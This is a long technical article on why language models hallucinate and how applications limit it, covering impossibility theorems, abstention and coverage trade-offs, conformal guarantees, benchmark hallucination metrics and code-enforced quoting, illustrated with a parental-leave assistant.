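For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound with numbers in it. They call a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, and they write sr for the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A birthday has 364 wrong answers if one ignores leap years. Take a billion training examples, 20 percent singletons and a perfectly calibrated model:

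- The singletons contribute 0.2000.
- The number of wrong answers takes off 2/364, or 0.0055.
- The size of the training set takes off (35 + 124.3)/31,623, or 0.0050.
- Calibration takes off nothing, because δ = 0.

That leaves 0.1895, so at least about 19 percent of all the model's responses, including abstentions, are wrong birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. For the same figures, its error rate is at most about 20 percent, so a cleverer method could improve on it very little.

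The proof relies on the fact that a model's output cannot depend on birthdays it has not seen. We can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, so any date the model gives for one of them has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the subject. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, points out that most country capitals appear many times in training data. The singleton rate is then zero and the bound is uninformative, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Errors are much more likely for dates from obituaries and details from the minutes of town meetings. They are also much more likely for most facts that a company keeps to itself, because public text may mention those once or never.

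### Why calibration carries the result

The example's result depends on setting δ to zero. If a model answers "I don't know" to everything, and 10 percent of the training answers are also "I don't know", the model gives that response a probability of 1 rather than 0.1, so δ is 0.9. The right-hand side of the bound then falls far below zero, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

A more useful model would memorise every birthday in its training data and abstain on all the others, so it would also never err. Each of its responses has a high probability under the model, but it gives no probability to the true birthdays that the training sample missed, which make up about 20 percent of the training distribution. Its δ is therefore about 0.2, just enough to cancel the singletons. A model can avoid these errors if it departs from the statistics of its training text by about as much as the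 error rate it avoids.

Pre-training discourages such a departure. It adjusts the model to minimise a loss, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a training text x. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the highly rated texts by a common factor and rescaling the rest so that the total stays at one. When the factor is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it has size δ. If δ were not zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so a flexible model that has reached a minimum must have a δ close to zero.

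Later training has other goals. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit their claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models, and in the *Nature* version they conclude that a properly trained assistant should be poorly calibrated. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

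The inequality holds for any system that assigns probabilities to responses, so it applies to the employee's whole chatbot, including the search and the checks. But nobody trains the whole chatbot to reproduce the statistics of its training text, so nothing keeps its δ small. A filter that replaces unsupported drafts with "I don't know" increases δ. The theorem still holds for such an application, but it does not rule out the application being free of errors.

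The picture changes if the system may not abstain. For questions with exactly one valid response out of C options, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without the calibration term:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest rate of misjudged items that any model of the given design can achieve. The paper's example is an old type of model that sees only the two preceding words. It must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so opt is one half and the model is wrong at least half the time, however its makers train it. If a designer requires an answer in every case, for example because a form field must contain a number, the application can't avoid errors by abstaining.

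### The database and the calculator

Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program with a fixed database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it abstains on any question that the database and calculator can't answer. If the database is correct, the program never makes a false statement.

The program counts as a language model in their mathematics, because any assignment of probabilities to responses does, but it contains no language model in the everyday sense. Software like this existed long before ChatGPT, and no sceptic ever said that it hallucinates. The example refutes the claim that every possible question-answering system must make errors, but a sceptic can fairly reply that the dispute was about products built on trained models.

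A simple design answers that objection. A language model reads the user's message, "whats the symbol 4 gold", and selects one of the questions in the database. Ordinary code then prints the stored question and answer. If the model selects the wrong entry, the user sees "Chemical symbol for silver: Ag", which is true but isn't what they asked. The language model is needed because no fixed list could anticipate every wording, but it writes none of the text on the screen. This design therefore counts as an application built on a language model. However, it can't explain, compare or summarise, which is what most people buy such applications for.

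Kalai and colleagues report that two theoretical papers, by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025), formalise this loss of range as a trade-off between validity and breadth. Here an invalid output is a hallucination, and breadth means producing the full range of valid outputs. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or suffer "mode collapse", meaning that there are valid outputs it never produces.

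This trade-off limits an application only to the extent that its users need variety. It is a serious limit for a general chatbot, whose users expect it to be able to write almost anything, but it may not matter for an application with a narrow task. The leave assistant needs to produce only a few dozen correct sentences about parental leave, and employees don't need it to produce others.

### The diagonal argument

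In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Their proof is set in what they call a formal world, where a function f assigns each input s a single correct output f(s). A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s.

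The definition has no category for abstention, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. A correct answer worded differently from that output also counts as a hallucination.

The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Models are programs, and one can put a suitable set of them into a numbered list, with a separate entry for each stage of training. One can also number all possible inputs. This gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each input. The corner of such a table might look like this:

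| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **six** | twelve | six |
| Model 1 | six | **I don't know** | sixteen |
| Model 2 | twelve | six | **sixteen** |
| Correct output f | twelve | six | twelve |

The last row is constructed so that each entry differs from the bold diagonal entry in its column. Model 0 is therefore wrong on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on through the whole list. In this example, model 1 abstained on input 1, which counts as an error.

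A small change makes the number of errors infinite. For each input, Xu and colleagues choose a correct output that differs from the outputs of all the models up to that row. Each model is then wrong on every input from its own number onwards, so model 500 is wrong on input 500 and every later input. The training stages of a single model also form a list, so there is such an f for every computable model. They add that a model can't prevent its own hallucinations, since a model that could would contradict the theorem.

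The diagonal argument applies to whole applications, not only to neural networks, because a row of the table can be any program that always returns an output. That program can be an entire application with a frozen database, a set of rules and a second model that checks the first. Adding another check produces a different program, which has its own row and its own error. Xu and colleagues likewise treat an ensemble, in which several models work together, as a single model for the purposes of the theorem.

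However, the proof establishes only a weak result about applications. It constructs the function f by changing a system's outputs. For the leave chatbot, this means that some conceivable company has a handbook that disagrees with the chatbot's answers, but the employee is asking about the handbook of one actual company. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must also hallucinate because the formal world is part of the real world, but a system that errs in some possible world need not err in the one where people use it.

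Xu and colleagues state that their own theorem does not apply to models with access to outside knowledge such as databases, because these models receive information about the correct answers beyond their training examples. The proof first fixes the system's outputs and then chooses correct answers that contradict them. If the chatbot reads the current handbook before it answers, changing the handbook changes the answer, so nobody can fix the answer first and then choose a handbook that contradicts it. Xu and colleagues consider both such designs and programmed guardrails potentially effective, but leave open whether they work at scale.

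They also name specific tasks on which a model must fail. One is to list every string of a given length in an alphabet of two letters. At length 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, far more than a model can write out in a realistic time. Another is to decide whether one statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language, follows from another. No program can do this correctly in all cases. These tasks are better evidence than the diagonal function because someone might really ask a model to do them, but an application can respond to both by saying that it can't do the task.

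### What is left once the system may abstain

Xu and colleagues write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. This fits poorly with their definition, under which silence would be wrong for almost every question. They then argue that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. They are right, because training data alone never determines the answer to an unseen question. But their claim is again about some possible world, and it does not apply to a system that looks the answer up.

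In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) works out what the computability argument still proves about systems that may abstain. Imamura counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination, so the interesting question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong, which is called its coverage.

Imamura's example uses formal theories such as the standard axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication. These axioms prove some statements, refute others and leave some undecided. Suppose a program always stops with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and that it answers "yes" to everything provable and "no" to everything refutable. The program would then be a method for separating the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such method exists. Any program that always stops and never errs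 must therefore answer "I don't know" to some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

This form of the obstacle disappears if the program can run forever, because it can then search through all possible proofs and respond when it finds a proof or a refutation. Imamura shows that a similar limit still applies to harder classes of question. A real application has to stop searching at some point, and it abstains if it has found no answer by then.

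The obstacle is also absent from subjects in which a program can settle every question, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues correctly list this subject as prone to hallucination, because deciding its statements can take an enormous amount of time. But a suitable program either finishes with the right answer or reports that it ran out of time. The entries of a company handbook are simpler still, since they form a finite list. Imamura claims no new theorem and notes that the existence of a method in principle doesn't show what a deployed language model will do.

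*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a different impossibility theorem, by Bastounis, and reports that this theorem also identifies saying "I don't know" as the way out. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct outcomes discourages models from abstaining, as do tests that give no credit for "I don't know." The paper cites a 20-dataset benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning made models 24 percent worse on average at abstaining. The proofs allow a system to avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but developers still have to build a system that abstains reliably.

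### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Besides abstaining, another reply to the diagonal argument is to accept its conclusion but deny that it has practical importance. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They use a more generous definition of hallucination, which is any output outside the set of acceptable outputs for an input. If the input asks whether the continuum hypothesis is true, for example, the set could include the reply that standard set theory can neither prove nor disprove it. Under this definition they prove a stronger version of the theorem, in which there is a single ground truth on which every language model errs infinitely often.

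Infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter an error only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, there is a training method that pushes the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, given enough examples. They assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the later questions and that every example answer is acceptable. They conclude that troubling hallucinations should be blamed on the data or the algorithm, not on the limits of computability. They cite a precedent from information theory, where engineers routinely disregard events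 whose probability they can make as small as they like.

The proof uses a simple program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer from its training data. It repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again and returns an empty string otherwise, much like the database in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample. Since the stored answers are all acceptable, its only failures are the blanks. If a blank counts as an abstention, the Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, and the proof shows that the share of questions it leaves unanswered can be reduced to almost nothing.

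The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula in the proof requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues say that the number can be huge and that nobody should use the method in practice. They also show that no other method does much better in the worst case without assumptions about language or about the truth. The theorem is a good answer to the diagonal argument because it accepts all of that argument's assumptions, but it does not estimate the error rate that a real product could reach.

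### The open world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025; not the Xu who wrote the 2024 paper) rejects both the diagonal proof and the reply to it. Bowen Xu objects that the proof needs infinitely many inputs, whereas real prompts and outputs have a limited length. With finitely many possible inputs, a system could in theory learn every correct answer, though the figures above show how little that helps. Bowen Xu also objects to a definition that allows only one correct answer per question and treats "I don't know" as wrong.

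The objection to Suzuki and colleagues is that they assume a closed world, in which future questions resemble past ones. In an open world, time, space and the range of tasks have no fixed bounds, and past experience may no longer predict what happens next. Bertrand Russell's turkey, for example, expects food every morning because food has always come, and it is wrong on the day it is slaughtered.

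Bowen Xu distinguishes errors by their origin. A model may contradict its own training data, which more training can in principle correct. It may also generalise wrongly from past examples to a new case. Xu regards these false generalisations as inevitable, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples and nothing in the examples shows which rule will hold. Xu classes errors that arise because the world has changed as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, so the answer of sixteen weeks from the superseded handbook would not be a hallucination.

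This argument is harder to dismiss than the diagonal proof because it involves no exotic functions and describes what happens to real products. Bowen Xu also anticipates two ways an application might escape it.

One option is to abstain on everything new. Bowen Xu agrees that answering "I don't know" would avoid many of the errors that others call inevitable, but thinks it would limit an intelligent machine too much. Xu expects a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x · 2 = x + x to be able to work out 1 · 2 without having stored the answer. That is a reasonable demand on artificial general intelligence, which is Xu's subject, but the shop doesn't make it of its refund assistant. A calculator can also work out 1 · 2 without having stored the answer, by applying a rule that its designers know to be correct, so a system can go beyond its records without guessing.

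The other proposed solution is to train a second model to detect the first one's errors. Bowen Xu replies that the detector must also judge cases unlike any it has seen, so it has the same problem. This applies to any learned detector, but not to code that compares "14 days" in a draft with the number in the order system, because the comparison works the same way for numbers that have never occurred before.

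Even an application with perfect records has to handle questions that users word in their own way. If it answers only questions that match its records exactly, a new wording cannot lead it to a wrong answer, but it will turn away an employee who asks about "time off for the baby" instead of "parental leave". If it accepts looser wording, something has to judge whether the question is about parental leave and whether the records can answer it. A learned model that makes this judgement has to generalise, and it will sometimes let through a question that the application should have declined.

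## How many questions must an application decline to keep its errors low?

The shop could prevent these errors and all other false statements by having its chatbot decline every question, but then customers would have no use for it. The shop has to weigh how many answers it gives up against how much reliability it gains.

Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's older model o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The newer model's accuracy was two percentage points lower, but it made about two thirds fewer errors.

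The newer model answered 48 percent of the questions and got 26 percent of all questions wrong, so 54 percent of the answers users received were false. That is lower than o4-mini's 76 percent, but an answer was still more likely to be false than correct. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, about 76 percent of its remaining answers would still have been wrong. Abstention lowers this share only if the system declines the questions that it would have got wrong.

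### Error rate against coverage

To pick those questions, engineers give each draft answer a confidence score. It may come from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, from how often repeated runs agree, or from a second model that rates the draft. The application displays the answer if the score reaches a threshold τ and declines otherwise. Two quantities then depend on τ:

coverage(τ) = P(score ≥ τ)

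error rate(τ) = P(answer is wrong, given that score ≥ τ)

Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. Suppose the company tests its leave assistant on 1,000 past questions, ranks the drafts by score and has its personnel department mark them. The invented results below show what happens at four thresholds.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Wrong, as a share of answers | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
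|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 with the highest scores | 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| The top 700 | 70% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| The top 850 | 85% | 20 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

This assistant has to decline about 300 questions to keep wrong answers below 1 percent of those it displays. If its score ranked every wrong draft below every right one, it would need to decline only 71. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay near 8 percent however many questions it declined. The number of refusals therefore depends on how well the score separates right drafts from wrong ones, and two applications built on the same model can need very different numbers.

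Some refusals are unavoidable even with a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy can never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer. If the handbook doesn't cover 40 of the 1,000 questions, an assistant that relies on it must decline those 40, whichever model it uses.

Some errors may also remain until the application declines every question. The wrong answer among the top 500 might be the "sixteen weeks" from the superseded handbook. The retrieved passage states that figure plainly and every repeated run produces it, so it scores as high as a correct answer. A threshold removes only errors that come with signs of doubt, so it would miss this one.

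### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold into the question itself. Their instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because −pt appears on both sides and cancels. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence is above the target.

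For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints 2, which is correct for a target of two thirds. Suppose the leave assistant is 80 percent confident of "six weeks". At t = 0.75 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 and the expected score is −1, so it should decline.

As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit. It is 99 at a target of 99 percent and 9,999 at 99.99 percent, the accuracy that the founder of Probably has set as a goal. At t = 1 no finite penalty is large enough, and a system that always has some doubt would never answer.

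A target of t keeps the share of wrong answers below 1 − t only if the confidence figures are calibrated. An overconfident model may attach 99 percent confidence to answers that are right only 80 percent of the time, and the threshold then lets through far too many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require a model to state probabilities. The tester asks the same questions under several targets and compares the rates of right and wrong answers. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every t, it gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. A company choosing a model could run this test on its own questions.

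Most of the tests that developers compete on encourage models to decline no questions at all. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination. Models with search still have an incentive to guess, because a guess can earn credit when the search finds nothing useful. Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance examination does and the American SAT used to do.

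An application developer therefore starts with a model whose makers had good reason to train it to guess, and needs it to behave as though it would lose 99 points for each mistake. Changing the instruction may not be enough. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and set the threshold for answering outside it, using examples whose answers people have already checked.

### Deleting doubtful claims

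Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for setting such a threshold. It works with any confidence score, including a badly calibrated one, and it gives a bound on errors without assumptions about how the model works. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto apply it to the separate claims within an answer:

1. Collect n calibration questions of the kind that users ask, and have the model draft an answer to each.
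2. Split each draft into claims and give every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many other drafts for the same question support it.
3. Have people mark each claim as correct or not.
4. For each question i, record r_i, the highest score of any false claim in the draft. Deleting every claim with a score of r_i or less would leave only correct ones. If the draft has no false claims, r_i is zero.
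5. Choose the tolerated error level α and sort the n values of r from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the value in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
6. When a user asks a new question, delete every claim with a score of q or less and display the rest.

Suppose an application has nine calibration questions and tolerates errors in 20 percent of answers. Then k = ⌈10 · 0.8⌉ = 8. If the sorted values are 0, 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, the threshold is the eighth, 0.60. A draft about parental leave might contain three claims: that first-year staff get six weeks (score 0.95), that the company pays full salary during leave (0.70), and that employees may split the leave into two blocks (0.40). The employee sees only the first two, because the third scores below the threshold.

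The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. Its r, which is unknown, is then equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions when all the values are sorted together. The chance that r is no higher than the value in position k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When r is that low, every false claim scores q or less, and step 6 deletes it. The guarantee holds however good the model is and however informative the score is.

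If the score is so poor that false claims often rank as high as true ones, q is high and the method deletes most of the answer. The guarantee holds even if every claim is deleted. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, and obtained guarantees of 80 to 90 percent correctness while keeping most of the original output. With a guarantee of 90 percent, users can still get a false claim in one answer out of ten.

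Later work has mostly tried to keep more of the text at the same error level. In a chain of reasoning, a correct step makes little sense if the method has deleted the step before it. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore keep or delete steps together with those they depend on. They achieved 90 percent factuality on this stricter standard while retaining at least 80 percent of the claims. Feng and colleagues (2025) adapted the technique to retrieval with Conformal-RAG, which scores claims using information from both the search and the model. It retained up to 60 percent more good claims than the older method applied directly, with the same guarantee. These methods make answers fuller, but their error levels are still too high for a vendor to advertise the answers as "hallucination-free".

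### Declining whole questions

A short answer such as "six weeks" has nothing to delete, so the application must either display it or decline. Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, draw several responses to the same question and have the model judge how similar they are. If the responses agree, the score is high. They then choose the threshold with conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the rule is to take the lowest threshold τ at which

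(wrong answers displayed on the calibration questions + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With the leave assistant's 1,000 marked questions and α = 1 percent, the top 700 pass, because (5 + 1)/1,001 is 0.6 percent, while the top 850 fail with 2.1 percent. With α = 0.5 percent, even the top 700 fail, and only the first threshold in the table is strict enough, so the assistant answers 200 fewer questions.

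The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the application declines. A reader of the sales brochure could easily mistake it for a limit on the share of displayed answers that are wrong. If an application answers only 20 percent of questions, a bound of 1 percent on all questions allows 5 percent of its answers to be wrong. A vendor can lower the share of all questions answered wrongly just by receiving more questions that the application declines.

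### How many marked examples a guarantee needs

Both methods fail if the calibration set is too small for the promise. In the method for claims, the position k can't be larger than n, because there are only n values to choose from. The condition ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ ≤ n simplifies to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For an error level of 0.5 percent, this requires at least 199 examples. With 100 examples, k = ⌈101 · 0.995⌉ = 101, but there are only 100 values. The only threshold that guarantees this error level is then one above every possible score, so the application deletes every claim. The rule for declining questions has the same problem. Even if the application made no mistakes on the 100 examples, (0 + 1)/101 is 0.99 percent, which exceeds 0.5 percent, so the application has to decline every question.

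A system that errs on 0.5 percent of questions has about a 61 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right, and one that errs on 3 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. Getting 100 questions right therefore hardly distinguishes a system from a better or worse one. For a target of 99.99 percent, the minimum is 9,999 marked examples, which is also the penalty for a mistake at that target.

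The minimum is also a poor choice. With exactly 199 examples, the threshold for claims is the highest of all the r values, so a single false claim made with high confidence in the calibration set can remove most of the text that users would have seen. With more examples, the method can tolerate a few such claims, but someone has to mark every example, and for a legal or medical application that person is expensive.

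### What the bound does and doesn't promise

The claims method guarantees that if n calibration questions and one new question are drawn from the same source, the probability that the displayed answer to the new question contains a false claim is at most α. This probability is an average over questions like those used for calibration and over the calibration sets that might have been drawn.

The second average, over possible sets of calibration examples, matters because a company calibrates once, or at least rarely, and then uses the threshold it got. With 199 examples and α = 0.5 percent, there is up to a 14 percent chance that the threshold's true error rate is above 1 percent, and the company has no way of noticing that its examples were unlucky. It can ask for a guarantee that holds with 95 percent confidence for the one threshold in use, but then it needs about 600 examples without an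 error to support a level of 0.5 percent.

An application can meet its promised average error rate and still err far more often on unusual questions. Suppose 90 percent of the questions to the leave assistant are routine and it errs on 0.1 percent of them, while the other 10 percent come from staff who work across a border and it errs on 4 percent of those. The overall rate is 0.49 percent, which meets a promise of 0.5 percent, but the cross-border staff face an error rate of one in 25, eight times the promised rate. The company can calibrate separately for groups it has identified in advance, if it marks enough examples in each. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed conformal methods for language models that give guarantees of this kind. Even then, the guarantee covers the average over a group rather than any single question.

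The guarantee also stops holding when the questions change. The company may publish a new leave policy, or buy another firm whose employees ask about different benefits. The old calibration questions then no longer resemble the new ones, and the symmetry argument fails. This is the open-world objection again, and conformal methods can address it only by collecting new examples. The guarantee also depends on the reference used to mark the drafts. If the personnel department marked them against the old handbook, the method bounds only the rate of disagreement with that handbook.

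### How current models balance answering and declining

AA-Omniscience is a public test that counts refusals separately from errors. The company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, built it. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 questions from business, health, law, software and other fields, each with one short exact answer. The models receive no documents or tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model sorts the responses into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The main score is

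100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50 percent. A model that declined every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. They add that declining every question is rare in practice, because the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65 percent.

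They also report a "hallucination rate", with a different denominator:

i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it can differ sharply from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had 39 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 percent accuracy and a rate of 26 percent. Jackson and colleagues count Haiku among the models with lower knowledge but higher reliability. Yet Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of all questions (26 percent of the 84 percent it didn't get right), which is more than it answered correctly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58 percent of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 56 percent of GPT-5's. A user who received an answer therefore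 had no more reason to trust it if it came from Haiku, despite Haiku's much lower hallucination rate.

Very small models can do well on the rate for the same reason. At one point Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1 percent, which means only that the model gave wrong answers to about 1 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues explain why this can be easy. A model with no ability in Māori, for example, can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with a little ability has to work out which of its answers to trust.

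The test changed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy and adds new ones, for a total of 3,000, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. On the old version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the new version, its hallucination rate is 4 percent and its accuracy is 48 percent. An error rate measured on one set of questions is therefore a weak basis for promising an error rate on another, even when both sets cover the same subjects.

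In November 2026 a trade report put a newer Google model at a similar level. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that it was "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a matching 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but only at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting the rate is 11 percent, with 58 percent accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Voss doesn't give the setting or the denominator.

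The report's denominator makes the model look worse than it is. If Carbon at the medium setting answers 55 percent of questions correctly, the 4.2 percent applies only to the other 45 percent, so the model is wrong on about 1.9 percent of all questions. That is about 3.3 percent of the answers it gives, again leaving partial answers aside.

The same calculation works for other models whose scores Artificial Analysis has published for version 1.1. The figures below are rounded percentages, and those for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

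| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 57 |

Anthropic's Fable has the highest accuracy of any model on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable's hallucination rate is higher than Opus's, although its answers are wrong much less often. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered another 1 percent of the test's questions, all of which it now declines, its rate would rise from 57 to 60 percent without any new errors, because the denominator would shrink.

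Which of these models is best depends on how serious a mistake is. On the official score, which uses a penalty of 1, Fable leads with 67 and Argon has 46. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a target of 90 percent, the same responses would give Argon about 29, Carbon about 16 and Fable about −29, so a program that declined every question would score higher than Fable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had included the higher penalty. But a developer who chose a model because it ranked first officially could end up with the wrong one for a task where errors are serious.

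Argon fails to give a full answer to half the questions, and about one in 25 of its answers marked right or wrong is still false. The questions are deliberately hard and the models have no documents to consult, so an assistant with the right handbook in its prompt should do better on questions about parental leave. The company can learn how much better only by marking the assistant's answers to its own employees' questions.

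## Which properties of an answer can ordinary code guarantee?

Ordinary code can guarantee some properties of every answer the company's leave assistant gives, whereas a test on past questions only measures how often the assistant errs on average. If a program copies a sentence from the handbook to the screen, the wording matches the handbook every time, however unreliable the model is. This is a guarantee by construction, a property that holds for every output because non-learned code enforces it. It covers only what the code controls, and it depends on some component that the user has to trust.

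### Quotations that bypass the model

Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a method for showing exact quotations, developed at Invetech, a firm that designs medical devices. The article first appeared in April 2024 under a bolder title, which survives in This Week Health's *Hallucination-Free RAG*. The method changes an ordinary retrieval application as follows:

1. Code cuts the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference string.
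2. The application puts the retrieved passages and their strings into the prompt. It instructs the model to write a short summary and to attach the right string to everything it quotes.
3. When the model has finished, code discards the text of each quotation and keeps only the string.
4. Code looks the string up in the index. If it finds a match, it displays the stored passage in a blue box. If not, the model has made up the string, and the quotation is invalid.

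Ordinary code can guarantee that every word in a blue box comes unchanged from a passage in the index. This guarantee depends on the index, the lookup and the code that draws the box. That code must also prevent the model's own text from looking like a blue box.

Yeung compared the method with a standard retrieval application on 60 questions. None of the quotations in the boxes contained a hallucination, which the design guarantees for any question. In the model's text outside the boxes, hallucinations fell from 12 percent to 2 percent, or from about seven answers to one. The quoted material was relevant in 92 percent of cases, up from 90 percent, a difference of one question. These figures suggest that the method does not harm the rest of the answer, but the test is too small to show that it helps.

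The model still chooses the passage, so it might select the paragraph for longer-serving staff and show the newcomer "sixteen weeks" in a box presented as accurate. Willison (2024) noted that the model may pick misleading quotes. The quoted paragraph may also depend on a condition in the paragraph before it, which is why Yeung recommends splitting documents where a reader would expect a break. Yeung adds that the reference strings are harder to create when a document has several revisions. If the index contains both handbooks, an exact quotation can come from the wrong one.

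### Citations that exist

The lookup in step 4 can also check citations on its own. Code searches a catalogue for every case number or document title in a draft and removes those it can't find. Legal publishers such as LexisNexis advertise linked citations, which need a real document to link to. This check guarantees that each cited document is in the catalogue, so the user has to trust the catalogue and the matching code.

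A real document may not support the sentence that cites it. Checking that a cited source exists is also less effective when identifiers are short. If a model invents a citation to page 43 of an 80-page handbook, the citation passes because page 43 exists. An invented citation with a full case name, court and year is much less likely to match a real case.

### Stored values and calculations

For a single figure, an application can have the model write a database query instead of a sentence. For the leave question, the query might be:

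`SELECT weeks FROM parental_leave WHERE service_year = 1 AND valid_to IS NULL`

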